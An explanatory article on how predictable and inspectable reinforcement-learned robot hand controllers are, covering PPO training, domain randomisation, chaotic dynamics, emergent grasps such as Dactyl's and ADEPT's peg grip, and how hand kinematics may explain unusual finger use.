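# How predictable and inspectable are robot controllers learned from scratch by reinforcement learning?

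## What is a controller learned from scratch, and what does it mean to predict or inspect it?

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, tens or hundreds of times a second. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, starting from equations for how the robot moves. Reinforcement learning (RL) produces them by trial and error, making behaviour that earns more of a numerical reward more likely. The resulting controller is called a policy. It is a function from readings to commands, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. When a policy is learned from scratch, training begins from random numbers and nobody shows the robot how to do the task, so the designers do not choose the policy's method. A robot hand may hold an object, or a legged robot may step, in a way that no person would have thought to program.

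Predictability is how well designers can know in advance what training will produce and how the result will behave. Inspectability is how well they can find out, from the controller itself, why it acts as it does. Prediction doesn't always require inspection, since a designer might forecast a gait from the length and weight of the legs without understanding the network at all.

### The training loop

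At each control step, the policy receives an observation, such as the joint angles and the direction of gravity, and computes an action, usually a small change to each joint's target position. A fraction of a second later, a reward function written by the designers returns a number. This function can be simple. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Dactyl, an OpenAI robot hand that turns a block to requested orientations. The reward at each step was the decrease in the angle between the block's orientation and the target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block, with no term for how the fingers moved.

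Training aims to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ sets how much less. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. A second network, the value network, learns to estimate the return that usually follows from a given state. Comparing this estimate with the return that followed an action gives the action's advantage, which is positive if the return was higher than usual. During training, the policy outputs probabilities instead of single commands, so it produces varied actions in similar states. Each update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, without anyone having to label the correct action.

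Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the standard recipe for these updates, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes of small adjustments over that batch. The danger is overreacting to one batch. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

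min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), with ε typically 0.2.

Once the probability of an action that went well has risen by a fifth, raising it further on the same evidence brings no more gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. Nine years later, *Sumo* (2026), a paper on robots that move objects with their whole bodies, describes algorithms of this type as a staple of training in simulation for real robots.

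### Simulation, and the step to the real robot

Learning from scratch takes so much trial and error that it would wear out a physical robot, so these controllers were trained in simulation. In *Fingers as Legs*, Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann (2026) trained a commercial robot hand to crawl on its fingertips by running 4,096 simulated copies at once, for 8,000 rounds of 24 steps each. At 50 steps a second, that is about six months of crawling. A further 5,000 rounds adapted the policy to the load of a battery and computer on the hand's back. Dactyl needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which OpenAI's machines generated in about 50 hours.

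Every simulator is inaccurate in some way. Dactyl's simulator turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls tendons, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. A policy can come to depend on such errors and then fail on the robot. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which designers vary the simulator's properties during training so that only behaviour that works across the whole range earns a high reward. Each episode of Dactyl's training drew new values for mass (0.5 to 1.5 times nominal), friction (0.7 to 1.3 times nominal) and object dimensions (within 5 per cent of nominal), and the simulator added sensor noise, delays and small random forces on the block. For the crawling hand, Kazemipour and colleagues measured fingertip friction at about 0.88 and trained across 0.30 to 1.30.

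Randomising the simulator greatly improved transfer to the physical hand. Over ten trials, the Dactyl policy trained with all randomisations completed a median of 13 consecutive successful rotations, while a policy trained without any had a median of 0. Training with randomisations needed 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 without. The randomised policy still performed better in simulation, where it reached a median of 50, the most the test allowed.

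This method has advanced further in legged robots than in robot hands. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which tries to apply the approach used for legged robots to hands, says it is widely used in industry for four-legged and humanoid robots, while manipulation within the hand remains a challenge. *Sumo* says that success in open-ended, real-world manipulation has so far come from learning from demonstrations. Hands trained from scratch are therefore mostly research systems, and the evidence about them comes from a modest number of laboratories, often with few trials on hardware.

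### What "from scratch" leaves to the designer

"From scratch" means the weights start as random numbers and training uses no human demonstrations, recorded motions or earlier policy. Plenty of work on robot hands uses such help. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) lists human motion data and teleoperated demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot remotely, among the field's practical techniques.

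It isn't always clear whether a controller counts as learned from scratch. Dactyl's main policy does, but Andrychowicz and colleagues had trouble training a version with one wrist joint locked, so they started it from the main policy instead. They did the same for a version that turns an octagonal prism. Neither version learned from human demonstrations, but both got part of their behaviour from the earlier network.

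Even in a clean case, the designers choose the robot's body, its sensors, its action format and the simulator, including how the simulator treats contact. Dactyl's policy received no readings from the touch sensors built into the hand because the team could not simulate them well, so it could not have learned a strategy that relies on reading fingertip pressure. In the crawling hand, each output can shift a joint's target by at most 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) per step, and the hand's factory controller moves the joint to that target.

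The designers' most important choice is the reward, and the amount of guidance it gives varies widely among controllers described as learned from scratch. Dactyl's reward did not specify how the fingers should move. The crawling hand's reward encourages each fingertip to stay near its own nominal position and favours a stepping rate that rises with the commanded speed, but it does not specify which finger steps when. It is worth checking whether the reward encouraged a behaviour before crediting training with discovering it.

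### A controller with stated purposes and one without

The crawling hand happens to contain both sorts of controller, one on top of the other. To make it hold a compass heading, Kazemipour and colleagues wrote a rule by hand, which amounts to this:

turn command = k × (target heading − current heading) + c, limited to the range used in training.

The factor k sets how sharply to turn for a given error. The offset c counters the hand's rightward drift of about 6 degrees a second. The limit keeps the command within the range used in training. When left turns of 30 degrees fell short, the designers could trace the problem to the offset, which also adds to left-turn commands and pushes them into the limit.

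The network beneath that rule takes 49 values at each step: 20 joint angles, 20 previous outputs, three numbers for the direction of gravity, three for the rate of rotation, and a three-number command. It keeps the last eight samples of each, which makes 392 inputs. These pass through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units to 20 outputs, one per joint. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias and, except at the output, applies a fixed curve that leaves positive numbers unchanged and flattens negative ones. The first layer has 392 × 512 weights and 512 biases, or 201,216 numbers. The later layers add 131,328, 32,896 and 2,580, for a total of 368,020.

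This controller is tiny by the standards of current AI, and it runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer that costs a few tens of dollars at most. Anyone with the file could print all its numbers on about 740 pages, at 500 numbers a page, and recompute any output with a calculator. But none of the numbers has a stated purpose, because training adjusted them all together in whatever direction raised the reward. The designers measured the hand's drift to the right and cancelled it, for example, but they did not trace it to particular numbers.

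Superposition is one proposed reason why single numbers inside a network are hard to interpret. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes many quantities and each quantity is spread over many units. Their argument concerns much larger networks that take camera images and instructions in words. It is an open question whether a network with 392 inputs and no camera mixes quantities as much, and such a network might be much easier to interpret.

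### What there is to predict

"Is it predictable?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

Before training, designers may use the robot's body, the reward and the simulator to predict which strategy the controller will learn. After training, they can watch what it does. The starting weights, the actions tried during training and the simulator's settings all vary randomly, so repeating the run with another seed (the number that fixes those random choices) can give a different result.

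Predicting a controller can mean predicting what it will do in a given state after training. A single step can be predicted exactly, because once designers switch off the random variation used in training, the same 392 input values always produce the same 20 output values. The next ten seconds are harder to predict because they also depend on everything the robot touches.

Predicting a controller can also mean forecasting when it will fail. In ten trials on the real hand with one block, one Dactyl policy completed 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 rotations (the count stopped at 50). The average, 18.8, is a fair summary of the policy but is nearly useless for forecasting the next trial. Inspecting the network also could not have revealed some failures, such as when an edge of the block got stuck in a screw hole that the simulator did not contain.

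### Why a fixed function can still surprise

A controller can be a fixed function and still behave unpredictably because it runs in a feedback loop. Each action moves the body, which changes the next observation and therefore the next action, so a small difference can grow over repeated cycles.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect by removing all randomness. They ran a deterministic policy on a walker in a deterministic simulator and changed only the torso's starting angle, by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly diverged. The paper measures this divergence with the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which two nearly identical runs separate. A small gap δ grows to roughly δe^(λt) after time t. The runs converge again if λ is negative, and the system is chaotic if λ is positive while the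 motion stays within bounds.

A positive λ limits how far ahead a forecast can be useful. If the initial error is δ and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). A sensor ten times as accurate therefore extends the forecast by only ln(10)/λ, however good the sensor was before.

Young and Pugeault trained policies with three RL algorithms on seven simulated tasks. On the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the algorithms produced stable behaviour, in which feedback shrank small errors. On all the walking and running tasks, every algorithm produced chaotic behaviour. With no commands, λ was zero, so the instability appeared only with the trained controllers, although the comparison is a little unfair because a walker without commands presumably falls over and stops moving. They did not test PPO, domain randomisation or physical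 robots, so the result shows that learned controllers can behave chaotically, but not how strongly this applies to a given robot hand.

Chaos also limits some predictions more than others. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that individual paths can diverge while their long-run statistics stay regular. It may therefore be possible to predict how often a walking robot stumbles in an hour, even if it is impossible to predict at which step it will stumble. Designers can also train controllers to behave less erratically. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) presents a method that favours action sequences that take fewer bits to describe, and reports more predictable and robust policies.

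Contact makes prediction harder, and robot hands are in contact with objects nearly all the time. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) had a precise industrial robot make different short pushes on a block, repeating each one 100 times. Some pushes ended in nearly the same place every time, others fanned out, and some split into separate clusters of outcomes. The spread was between 10 and 40 per cent of the expected motion, although the repeats were indistinguishable in the sensor data. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) traced most of the variation in a related set of pushes to friction that varies with the block's orientation on the surface, and described the variability as "explainable but inevitable in practice". The physics was close to deterministic, and the apparent randomness came from details that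 a robot does not normally measure.

Several contacts at nearly the same moment are harder still, and they are common when five fingertips land on a block or a floor. A phone dropped flat on a floor, for example, can pivot one way if its left corner lands slightly earlier and the other way if its right corner does. Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, show that such outcomes are extremely sensitive to the order of impacts, and that simulators commonly lack the accuracy to predict the order and pick one by a rule of thumb. A policy may therefore learn to rely on an outcome that happens only some of the time in reality.

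### Looking from outside and looking inside

Inspection can mean describing behaviour from outside. Researchers film the robot, log which fingers touch what, sort the grasps into types, change the friction or the load and see what happens, or fit a simpler model to the policy's inputs and outputs. These methods don't examine the network's internals, so they would work equally well on a hand-written controller or an animal. Their weakness is that different internal causes can produce the same motion. Ahmed and colleagues describe a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or triggered the closing too early, and the two faults need different fixes.

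Inspection can also mean reading the network's activity while it runs, to find which quantities it tracks and which of them drive the output. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) calls the decision process inside such a network a black box. The phrase is common but slightly misleading, because nothing in the network is hidden. We lack a true description of it that is much shorter than the 368,020 numbers.

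A network can carry information that its output never uses, so finding a quantity in the network's activity doesn't show that the quantity affects the output. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reserves the term mechanistic interpretability for work that identifies the causal mechanisms behind an output, and found relatively little work of any kind on interpreting robot networks. The usual causal test is to hold an internal signal at a chosen value while the robot runs and see whether the motion changes as expected from the signal's supposed meaning.

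## What grasps and finger motions have robot hands found without being shown any?

Most of the evidence about the grasps and finger motions that robot hands learn for themselves comes from people watching a trained hand and naming what it does. Dactyl, the OpenAI hand that learned to turn a block, held it in ways that people use every day. Some other learned grips look wrong. One simulated hand learned to insert a peg while gripping it between the index and little fingers, without using the thumb.

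### Dactyl's grasps

Dactyl's policy controlled the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move, such as bending one joint). The block started on the palm. Each time the hand turned it close to the requested orientation, the hand received a new target orientation, until the block fell.

About 12 times a second, the policy received only 22 numbers: the positions of the five fingertips (15 numbers), the position of the object (3) and the rotation still needed to reach the target (4). It received no joint angles, because those sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate. Andrychowicz and colleagues also left out the object's current orientation by accident, but this made little difference. The network had a memory, so it could combine readings over time.

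According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), the blog post that announced the work, the team classified the hand's grasps with the GRASP taxonomy. This is a published catalogue of the ways people hold things, which sorts grasps by features such as which parts of the hand press against each other. The team identified six types:

- Tip pinch: the tip of the thumb presses against the tip of one finger, as when a person picks up a needle.
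- Palmar pinch: the soft pads of the thumb and one finger face each other, as when a person holds a card.
- Tripod: the thumb and two fingers hold the object from three sides.
- Quadpod: the thumb and three fingers hold it.
- Five-finger precision grasp: all five fingertips surround the object, as on the lid of a jar.
- Power grasp: the fingers wrap round the object and press it against the palm, as on the handle of a hammer.

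The first five are all precision grasps, in which the fingertips hold the object. For these, the hand tended to use its little finger where people use the index or middle finger, but otherwise the list could describe a person's grasps.

This evidence is qualitative. Andrychowicz and colleagues show a picture of each grasp and a video, without counting how often each grasp occurred or checking whether independent observers would choose the same labels. A grasp type also describes a still posture, while Dactyl was always turning the object towards its next target. A five-fingered hand passes through many postures in several minutes of turning, and some would probably match a catalogue entry by chance. The pictures show that these postures occurred, but not that the policy depended on them. The version with one wrist joint locked handled the object more deliberately and showed many of the grasps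 frequently, so their frequency seems to depend on details of the set-up.

Between grasps, Dactyl used finger pivoting and finger gaiting. In pivoting, two fingers hold the object and it turns about the line between them, like a wheel on an axle. In gaiting, some fingers hold the object while others let go, move and take a new hold. Dactyl also made controlled use of gravity, so that the object's weight helped move it.

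Andrychowicz and colleagues compare Dactyl's pivoting with human development. Young children tend to pivot objects with the lower and middle segments of their fingers, while adults mostly use the last segment, as Dactyl did. A simpler explanation may be that the fingertips were the only parts of the hand whose positions the policy received.

### When finger gaiting appears

Fingers that keep their original hold can turn an object only as far as their joints reach, which is a practical reason to expect gaiting. To turn it further, the hand has to break contact and renew it, or let the object pivot.

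Whether training finds a gait is less certain. In *On the Feasibility of Learning Finger-gaiting In-hand Manipulation with Intrinsic Sensing*, Khandate, Haas-Heger and Ciocarlie (2021) trained a simulated hand to keep turning an object with its fingertips alone, without support from the palm. The policy received joint positions and, for each fingertip, the place, direction and force of contact. The reward was the object's speed of rotation about a chosen axis, up to a cap, and applied only while at least three fingertips were touching the object.

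When every training episode began from the same grasp, with all fingers in contact, the policy turned the object a little way and then dropped it. When episodes began from a wide variety of stable grasps, with different fingers on and off the object, it learned to gait. RL explores through random movements, which are more likely to lose a contact than to make a useful new one. A hand that starts with every finger on the object therefore tends to lose contact with one finger after another until the object falls. It rarely reaches the middle of a successful gait, so it has little chance to learn from it. The designers didn't show this hand how to gait, but they did start it in the kinds of grasp that a gait passes through.

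Sensing also seems to influence which gait the hand learns. *TactileLab* (2026) describes pinch-gaiting, in which two opposing fingers steady the object while the others alternately touch and release it to turn it. The pattern appeared in policies that received dense touch readings, which map the depth of contact and the sideways motion across each fingertip. It did not appear with joint sensing alone or with a few contact numbers. Gaiting in general doesn't require dense touch, since Dactyl had no touch readings and Khandate and colleagues used seven numbers per finger.

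Gaiting doesn't require learning. *A Tactile-Informed Bi-Level Framework with Complementary Motion-Contact Planning and Tracking* (2025) presents a controller that plans its motions from a model of the hand and object. The controller produced what the paper calls a "human-like" gait, in which two opposing fingers make and break contact together. If planning and trial and error both produce gaits, then gaits probably come more from the task of turning an object in the hand than from RL.

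A designer could therefore reasonably predict that a hand rewarded for large rotations will use finger gaits, but which fingers will lift, and when, is harder to predict. Even the first prediction can fail. Khandate and colleagues mention another group's policies, which occasionally threw the object and caught it in the required orientation.

### Using a wall to get a grip

Some learned solutions rely on things outside the hand, such as a wall, a table edge or gravity, to do what the fingers can't do alone. Roboticists call this extrinsic dexterity. People often do it too, for instance when they slide a coin to the edge of a table to pick it up.

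Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, studied this kind of problem using a gripper with only two parallel fingers. The gripper had to grasp a large flat box by its side, but the box lay flat, so the required grasp would have put part of the gripper inside the table. The reward combined a term for how close the gripper was to the required grasp with a penalty for how much of that grasp was still below the tabletop, and neither term involved walls.

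The policy learned to use the upper finger to push the box against the wall of its bin until the box tilted. Once the lower finger was underneath, the gripper let the box drop onto it and then moved into the required grasp. Flipping the box until it stood on its side also worked. A single network could use either method, depending on the situation.

During training, some policies got stuck trying to scoop the box up with the lower finger, which looks more direct. This can't work with a parallel gripper because its fingers can't move freely enough to roll underneath the box into the grasp, so the roundabout method suited this robot better.

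On a real robot, the policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts, over ten test cases with ten attempts each. A policy trained without it succeeded in 33 per cent. The test objects included bottles and tubs, although training used only boxes.

Zhou and Held describe the use of the wall as emergent. Training did find the manoeuvre without a reward term for it, but they had supplied most of what it needed. They put the box in a bin, gave the arm enough room to reach the walls, and used a low-level controller that yields on contact instead of forcing its way through. The penalty also gave the policy credit for raising the hidden grasp above the tabletop. With the walls removed, the success rate was zero and the policies pushed the box off the table.

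More recent systems are designed from the start to use their surroundings. *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity* (2025) extends the use of table edges and walls to hands with several fingers, in simulation and on a real robot. *Leveraging Extrinsic Dexterity for Occluded Grasping on Grasp Constraining Walls* (2025) applies a hierarchy of learned policies in settings where walls restrict the available grasps. These systems may well be more capable, but they are weaker evidence of unprompted discovery because their designers chose the strategy in advance.

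### A peg held between the index and little fingers

The clearest recent examples of strange grasps come from *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Michigan. The team trained robot arms with hands to pick up a peg from a table, turn it upright and insert it into a board. They used two robots, one with the four-fingered Allegro hand and one with the five-fingered Sharpa hand, and compared two ways of training.

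One was to train on the insertion task from scratch. The reward at each step was

r = exp(−10d) + 5 exp(−15e),

where d is the distance from the peg to the farthest tracked part of the hand, and e measures how far the peg is from its final position and orientation. The reward rises as the hand closes in on the peg and as the peg approaches the hole. It does not depend on which fingers hold the peg.

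The other way began with general practice at picking up 16 simple shapes, such as cylinders and cones of various sizes, and moving them to random positions and orientations. Gravity started at zero and increased as the policy improved. This stage took about 57 years of simulated experience for the Allegro robot and 228 for the Sharpa robot, added up over 16 policies training in parallel. Lee and colleagues then copied the behaviour into a new network with the inputs needed for insertion and trained a new value network while holding the policy fixed. Finally, they adjusted the policy with PPO in very small steps, because at the original learning rate success fell to zero within a few updates.

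Neither route used human demonstrations, and the general practice itself started from random weights, so nobody showed the robot either set of grasps.

Lee and colleagues show four grasps by policies trained on insertion from scratch. In two, the hand holds the peg with only the index and little fingers. In the other two, the fingers curl as far as they can and a single finger wraps round the peg. Policies with general practice instead wrapped several fingers round the peg and caged it. Lee and colleagues call the from-scratch grasps functional for insertion but less stable, because they have fewer points of contact.

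Because of its general practice, the policy sometimes grasped the peg from below. This worked for lifting and moving the peg, which was all that practice had required. But the peg's legs must point down towards the hole for it to go into the board, and a hand underneath is in the way. Further training on insertion removed this grasp but kept the wrapped fingers.

None of the practised grasps worked on a dinner plate, which is larger and flatter than the practice shapes. After further training, the Allegro robot learned to pick up plates and put them in a rack, including how to flip an upside-down plate and grasp it again. On the real robot, this succeeded in six out of ten attempts.

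Training from scratch was also unreliable. The task had 50 levels of difficulty. As the level rose, the goal moved from a point above the peg to the bottom of the hole, and conditions became more varied. Of ten from-scratch runs with different seeds, most stalled well below level 6, and only a few reached it, after about 9 billion simulation steps. All five runs of the full method, which includes general practice, reached level 50. The general practice took 8 billion steps and can serve many tasks.

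The grasp comparison has several weaknesses. It consists of pictures, with no count of how often each grasp appeared and no test of how much force would dislodge the peg. The captions place the from-scratch policies at level 50, so these policies presumably come from rare successful runs, and Lee and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. They also do not name the hand in their description. If it was the Allegro, which has a thumb and three fingers, the "pinky" must be its outermost finger. Lee and colleagues ran only the policies with general practice on the real robots, so the strange grasps appeared only in simulation.

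The rewards also differed. During general practice, the policy was rewarded for moving an object towards its goal only while the thumb and at least one other finger were each pressing with more than 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A grip between the index and little fingers would have earned none of that reward. The insertion reward had no such condition. Handling many shapes may well encourage sensible grasps, as Lee and colleagues argue, but the general-practice reward also discouraged thumbless grasps from the start. Training on insertion from scratch with the same thumb condition would help to separate the two explanations.

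### What makes a grasp unlike a human one

The examples so far differ from human grasps in three ways. Dactyl's pinch is an ordinary human grasp made with a different finger. The two-finger grip on the peg has a different pattern of contact, since a person would hardly ever hold a peg without the thumb. A policy that throws the object and catches it differs in timing.

Force is the hardest difference to see, because on film a hand that presses too hard can look exactly like one that presses gently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) describes training a hand to rotate a simplified model of a threaded part. The designers made part of the simulated object thicker to stop the policy from learning to push hard from below.

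*Task-oriented grasping for dexterous robots using postural synergies and reinforcement learning* (Dimou, Santos Victor and Moreno, 2026) describes an earlier system by Mandikal and Grauman that rewarded a robot for touching the same regions of an object as people do. The robot's finger postures still looked unnatural.

Researchers have begun to measure human likeness, but their metrics capture different things. *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025) uses the distance between matching points on the robot hand and a recorded human hand as a training signal. This distance captures posture but not force.

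Other papers rely on judges' opinions. *DexTaG* (2026) reports a survey in which 11 people compared videos of three policies handling a marker pen. The policy trained with touch data received 55.8 per cent of the 165 votes, where an even split would have given it 33 per cent. *SynManDex* (2026) scores likeness from 1 to 5, giving 60 per cent of the weight to an AI model that looks at images and 40 per cent to human judges. It assesses physical success separately, by checking contacts, collisions and whether the hand can lift the object. This separation is useful because a judge who knows that a grasp failed may start to see it as unnatural.

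These measurements mostly come from systems that learn from human data. For Dactyl and the peg, the researchers relied on their general knowledge of how people hold things. A stricter comparison would use recordings of people doing the same task with the same object, and would account for differences between people.

Even policies that learned by RL from recorded human hand poses sometimes produced unnatural ones in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025). The thesis attributes this mainly to errors in the recordings, especially for the little finger, and to conflict between imitating the pose and completing the task. An odd grasp is therefore not a reliable sign that a controller learned from scratch.

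### Strange grasps and bad grasps

A strange-looking grasp is an unreliable sign of failure. In the peg experiments, a bizarre grip between the index and little fingers was good enough for insertion, while a natural-looking grip from below, with the fingers wrapped round the peg, made insertion impossible. *DexTaG* reports that one comparison policy picked up the marker pen with an unnatural grasp but failed to pick up a hammer.

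In one of the few direct comparisons of success rates, Dimou and colleagues trained a simulated hand to lift a hammer, a torch and a light bulb. A policy that controlled each finger joint separately produced unnatural postures that left some fingers unused, and it lifted the object in 66 per cent of 5,000 trials. Another policy, which chose from a compressed range of postures derived from 2,596 human grasps, used ordinary power grasps and succeeded in 83 per cent.

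This looks like good evidence that human-like grasps work better, but I would not put much weight on the size of the gap.

Dimou and colleagues trained each version with only two seeds and tested the best policy from each. When they varied how many numbers described a posture, the human-derived version scored 83 per cent with two numbers, 68 with three, 84 with four and 81 with five. They attribute the 68 to an experimental artefact, but a swing of that size is nearly as large as the gap between the two methods. Choosing two numbers at each step is also easier to learn than controlling every joint, whether or not the resulting postures look human.

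A grasp that succeeds at the first lift may still become unstable in later tasks. Dimou and colleagues suggest this might happen with the unnatural grasps, and Lee and colleagues suggest much the same for the peg. Both suggestions are plausible, since more contacts usually give a firmer hold, but neither group reports testing this by pushing or shaking the object.

A strange grasp might also work only because the simulator models contact incorrectly. Simulated fingers can sink slightly into an object, which may allow a hold that solid fingers would not have. Zhou and Held noticed that their simulator sometimes created unrealistic contacts at its default settings, so they halved its time step and changed how it handled slipping. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, found no paper that reports how far the hand sank into the object in the simulator where its policy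 ran. It also found that almost all the work uses just four models of hand, so the known learned grasps come from a narrow range of hands. Measuring how far the fingers sink into the peg in the two-finger grip, and trying the grip a few times on a real hand, would show whether it works only because of errors in simulated contact.

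## Does the build of the hand explain the unusual grasps?

The little finger of the Shadow hand has one more degree of freedom than the index, middle and ring fingers, which makes it more dexterous. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that this "may be" why Dactyl preferred it in precision grasps. Two sentences later, they conclude without hedging that the system adapts human grasps to the abilities of its own body.

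If the explanation is right, a designer could look at a table of joints before training and guess which fingers the policy will use.

### The Shadow hand, joint by joint

Shadow Robot's specification, *Shadow Dexterous Hand* (2025), lists 24 joints and 20 motors. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the same totals for the older version that OpenAI used.

| Part | Joints and their ranges | Independent motions |
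|---|---|---|
| Index, middle and ring fingers (each) | End joint 0 to 90°; middle joint 0 to 90°; knuckle, bending −15 to 90°; knuckle, sideways −20 to 20° | 3 |
| Little finger | The same four, plus a palm joint, 0 to 45° | 4 |
| Thumb | Five joints: −15 to 90°, −40 to 40°, −12 to 12°, 0 to 70°, −60 to 60° | 5 |
| Wrist | Two joints: −40 to 28°, −28 to 8° | 2 |

A finger with four joints has only three independent motions because its end and middle joints move together, and the middle joint is always bent at least as far as the end joint.

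Shadow Robot says the little finger has a joint in the palm so that it can swing round to face the thumb. A pinch between thumb and little finger is close to what the joint is for, which supports the idea that the hand's build explains the unusual grasps.

The hand's four fingers are all the same length, with staggered knuckles that put the fingertips roughly where a person's would be. Equal length removes one handicap of the human little finger, which is shorter than its neighbours, but it can't explain why Dactyl used the little finger more than the index finger.

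### What an extra joint adds

"More dexterous" can be given an exact meaning. Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak (2023), in *LEAP Hand*, use a measure called manipulability, which they take from earlier work by Yoshikawa:

w = √det(J Jᵀ)

Here J, the Jacobian, is a grid of numbers with one column per joint. Each column gives the fingertip's velocity when that joint turns at 1 radian per second and the others stay still. Jᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. Plotting the fingertip velocity for every combination of joint speeds whose squares add up to 1 gives an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in three dimensions, and w is proportional to its area or volume. When the fingertip cannot move in some direction, the shape is flat and w is zero.

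Take a finger that moves only in a plane, with links of 4 cm and 3 cm bent at a right angle. Put the base joint at the origin and the first link along the x axis, so that the fingertip is at (4, 3). Turning the base joint moves the fingertip at (−3, 4) cm per second, and turning the outer joint moves it at (−3, 0). With two joints, w is the size of the determinant of J:

w = |(−3)(0) − (−3)(4)| = 12 cm²

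Now add a joint 5 cm behind the base, on the line of the first link. The fingertip is 9 cm ahead of the new joint and 3 cm to the side, so turning this joint moves it at (−3, 9). With three joints, the square of w is the sum of the squares of the same calculation for every pair of joints (mathematicians call this the Cauchy–Binet formula). The original pair gives 12, the new joint with the base joint gives 15, and the new joint with the outer joint gives 27:

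w = √(12² + 15² + 27²) = √1,098 ≈ 33 cm²

The same formula shows why adding a joint can never lower w in a given pose. The existing pairs of joints contribute what they did before, and each new pair adds a square, which is never negative. The same argument holds in three dimensions, with sets of three joints in place of pairs.

The Shadow hand's palm joint swings the little finger across the palm towards the thumb, whereas the joint in the example adds to the finger's curl. The figure of 33 therefore illustrates the principle and is not a measurement of the hand. The count of motions does apply to the hand. A fingertip can move in three directions, and the index, middle and ring fingers each have exactly three independent motions, so an awkward pose can leave them unable to move the fingertip in one direction. The little finger has a fourth motion, so in most poses it can keep its fingertip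 still while the rest of the finger changes posture. This could be useful when it has to hold a block while its neighbours move.

Manipulability, however, does not measure how much force a finger can apply. When a fingertip presses on something, every joint in the finger has to resist the load, so an extra joint cannot increase the fingertip's maximum force in a given pose and may reduce it. Because holding a block takes both movement and force, a higher w does not by itself make a finger better at pinching.

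### Freer fingers and learned behaviour

Shaw and colleagues provide a rough check on how well manipulability predicts what a hand learns to do. They built LEAP Hand, a low-cost hand with three fingers and a thumb, and compared it with the Allegro hand and with LEAP-C, a version of LEAP Hand with the same motors and parts but differently arranged knuckle joints. For each hand, they calculated manipulability (w) in three finger poses. They also calculated how much space the thumb and each finger can both reach, by sampling 25,000 random postures and recording the points where the two fingertips touched.

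They then trained policies with PPO in simulation to turn a cube. The policies received only joint angles as input. The reward rose with the cube's turning speed, up to 0.25 radians per second, with penalties for effort and for leaving a stable grasp.

| Hand | w, finger down (cm³) | w, finger up (cm³) | w, finger curled (cm³) | Space shared by thumb and index (cm³) | Cube speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
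| Allegro | 0.008 | 0.0000004 | 24 | 409 | 0.083 |
| LEAP-C | 0.0000016 | 0.0001 | 93 | 835 | 0.221 |
| LEAP | 2.0 | 2.4 | 45 | 1,126 | 0.229 |

Manipulability predicts these speeds poorly. With the finger down, Allegro's manipulability is about 5,000 times that of LEAP-C, but Allegro turned the cube less than half as fast. With the finger curled, LEAP-C has twice the manipulability of LEAP but was slightly slower. The cap on the reward hides some of the difference between the two LEAP versions, since both were already close to the cap of 0.25 and could earn little more reward by turning the cube faster.

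The three hands rank in the same order by speed as by how much space the thumb and finger can both reach, whether that finger is the index, middle or ring finger. Three hands are a small sample, but this measure is closer to what the Shadow hand's palm joint is for. Researchers could calculate it for each Shadow finger, with the palm joint free and locked, without training anything.

The joints also affected how the fingers moved. LEAP can spread its fingers when they are extended, so it supported the cube from the sides. Allegro cannot, and Shaw and colleagues report that it had to let go of the cube periodically to turn it. This is fairly direct evidence that a hand's build can change how a learned controller makes contact with an object, but the comparison doesn't isolate the joints, because Allegro also has different motors and proportions.

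### Why people use the index finger

People have a mobile little finger too. *The unexpected importance of the fifth digit during stone tool production* (Key, Dunmore and Marzke, 2019) describes the joint at the base of the fifth metacarpal, the palm bone that carries the little finger. The joint's saddle shape lets the bone bend and rotate at the same time, which helps the little finger face the thumb. This bone moves further than the palm bones of the other three fingers. The Shadow hand's palm joint is in effect a simplified copy of this human joint.

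This makes the explanation incomplete. If extra mobility at the base were enough to make the little finger the best partner for the thumb, people should favour it too. Explaining why Dactyl differs from people also requires explaining why people don't take advantage of the same joint.

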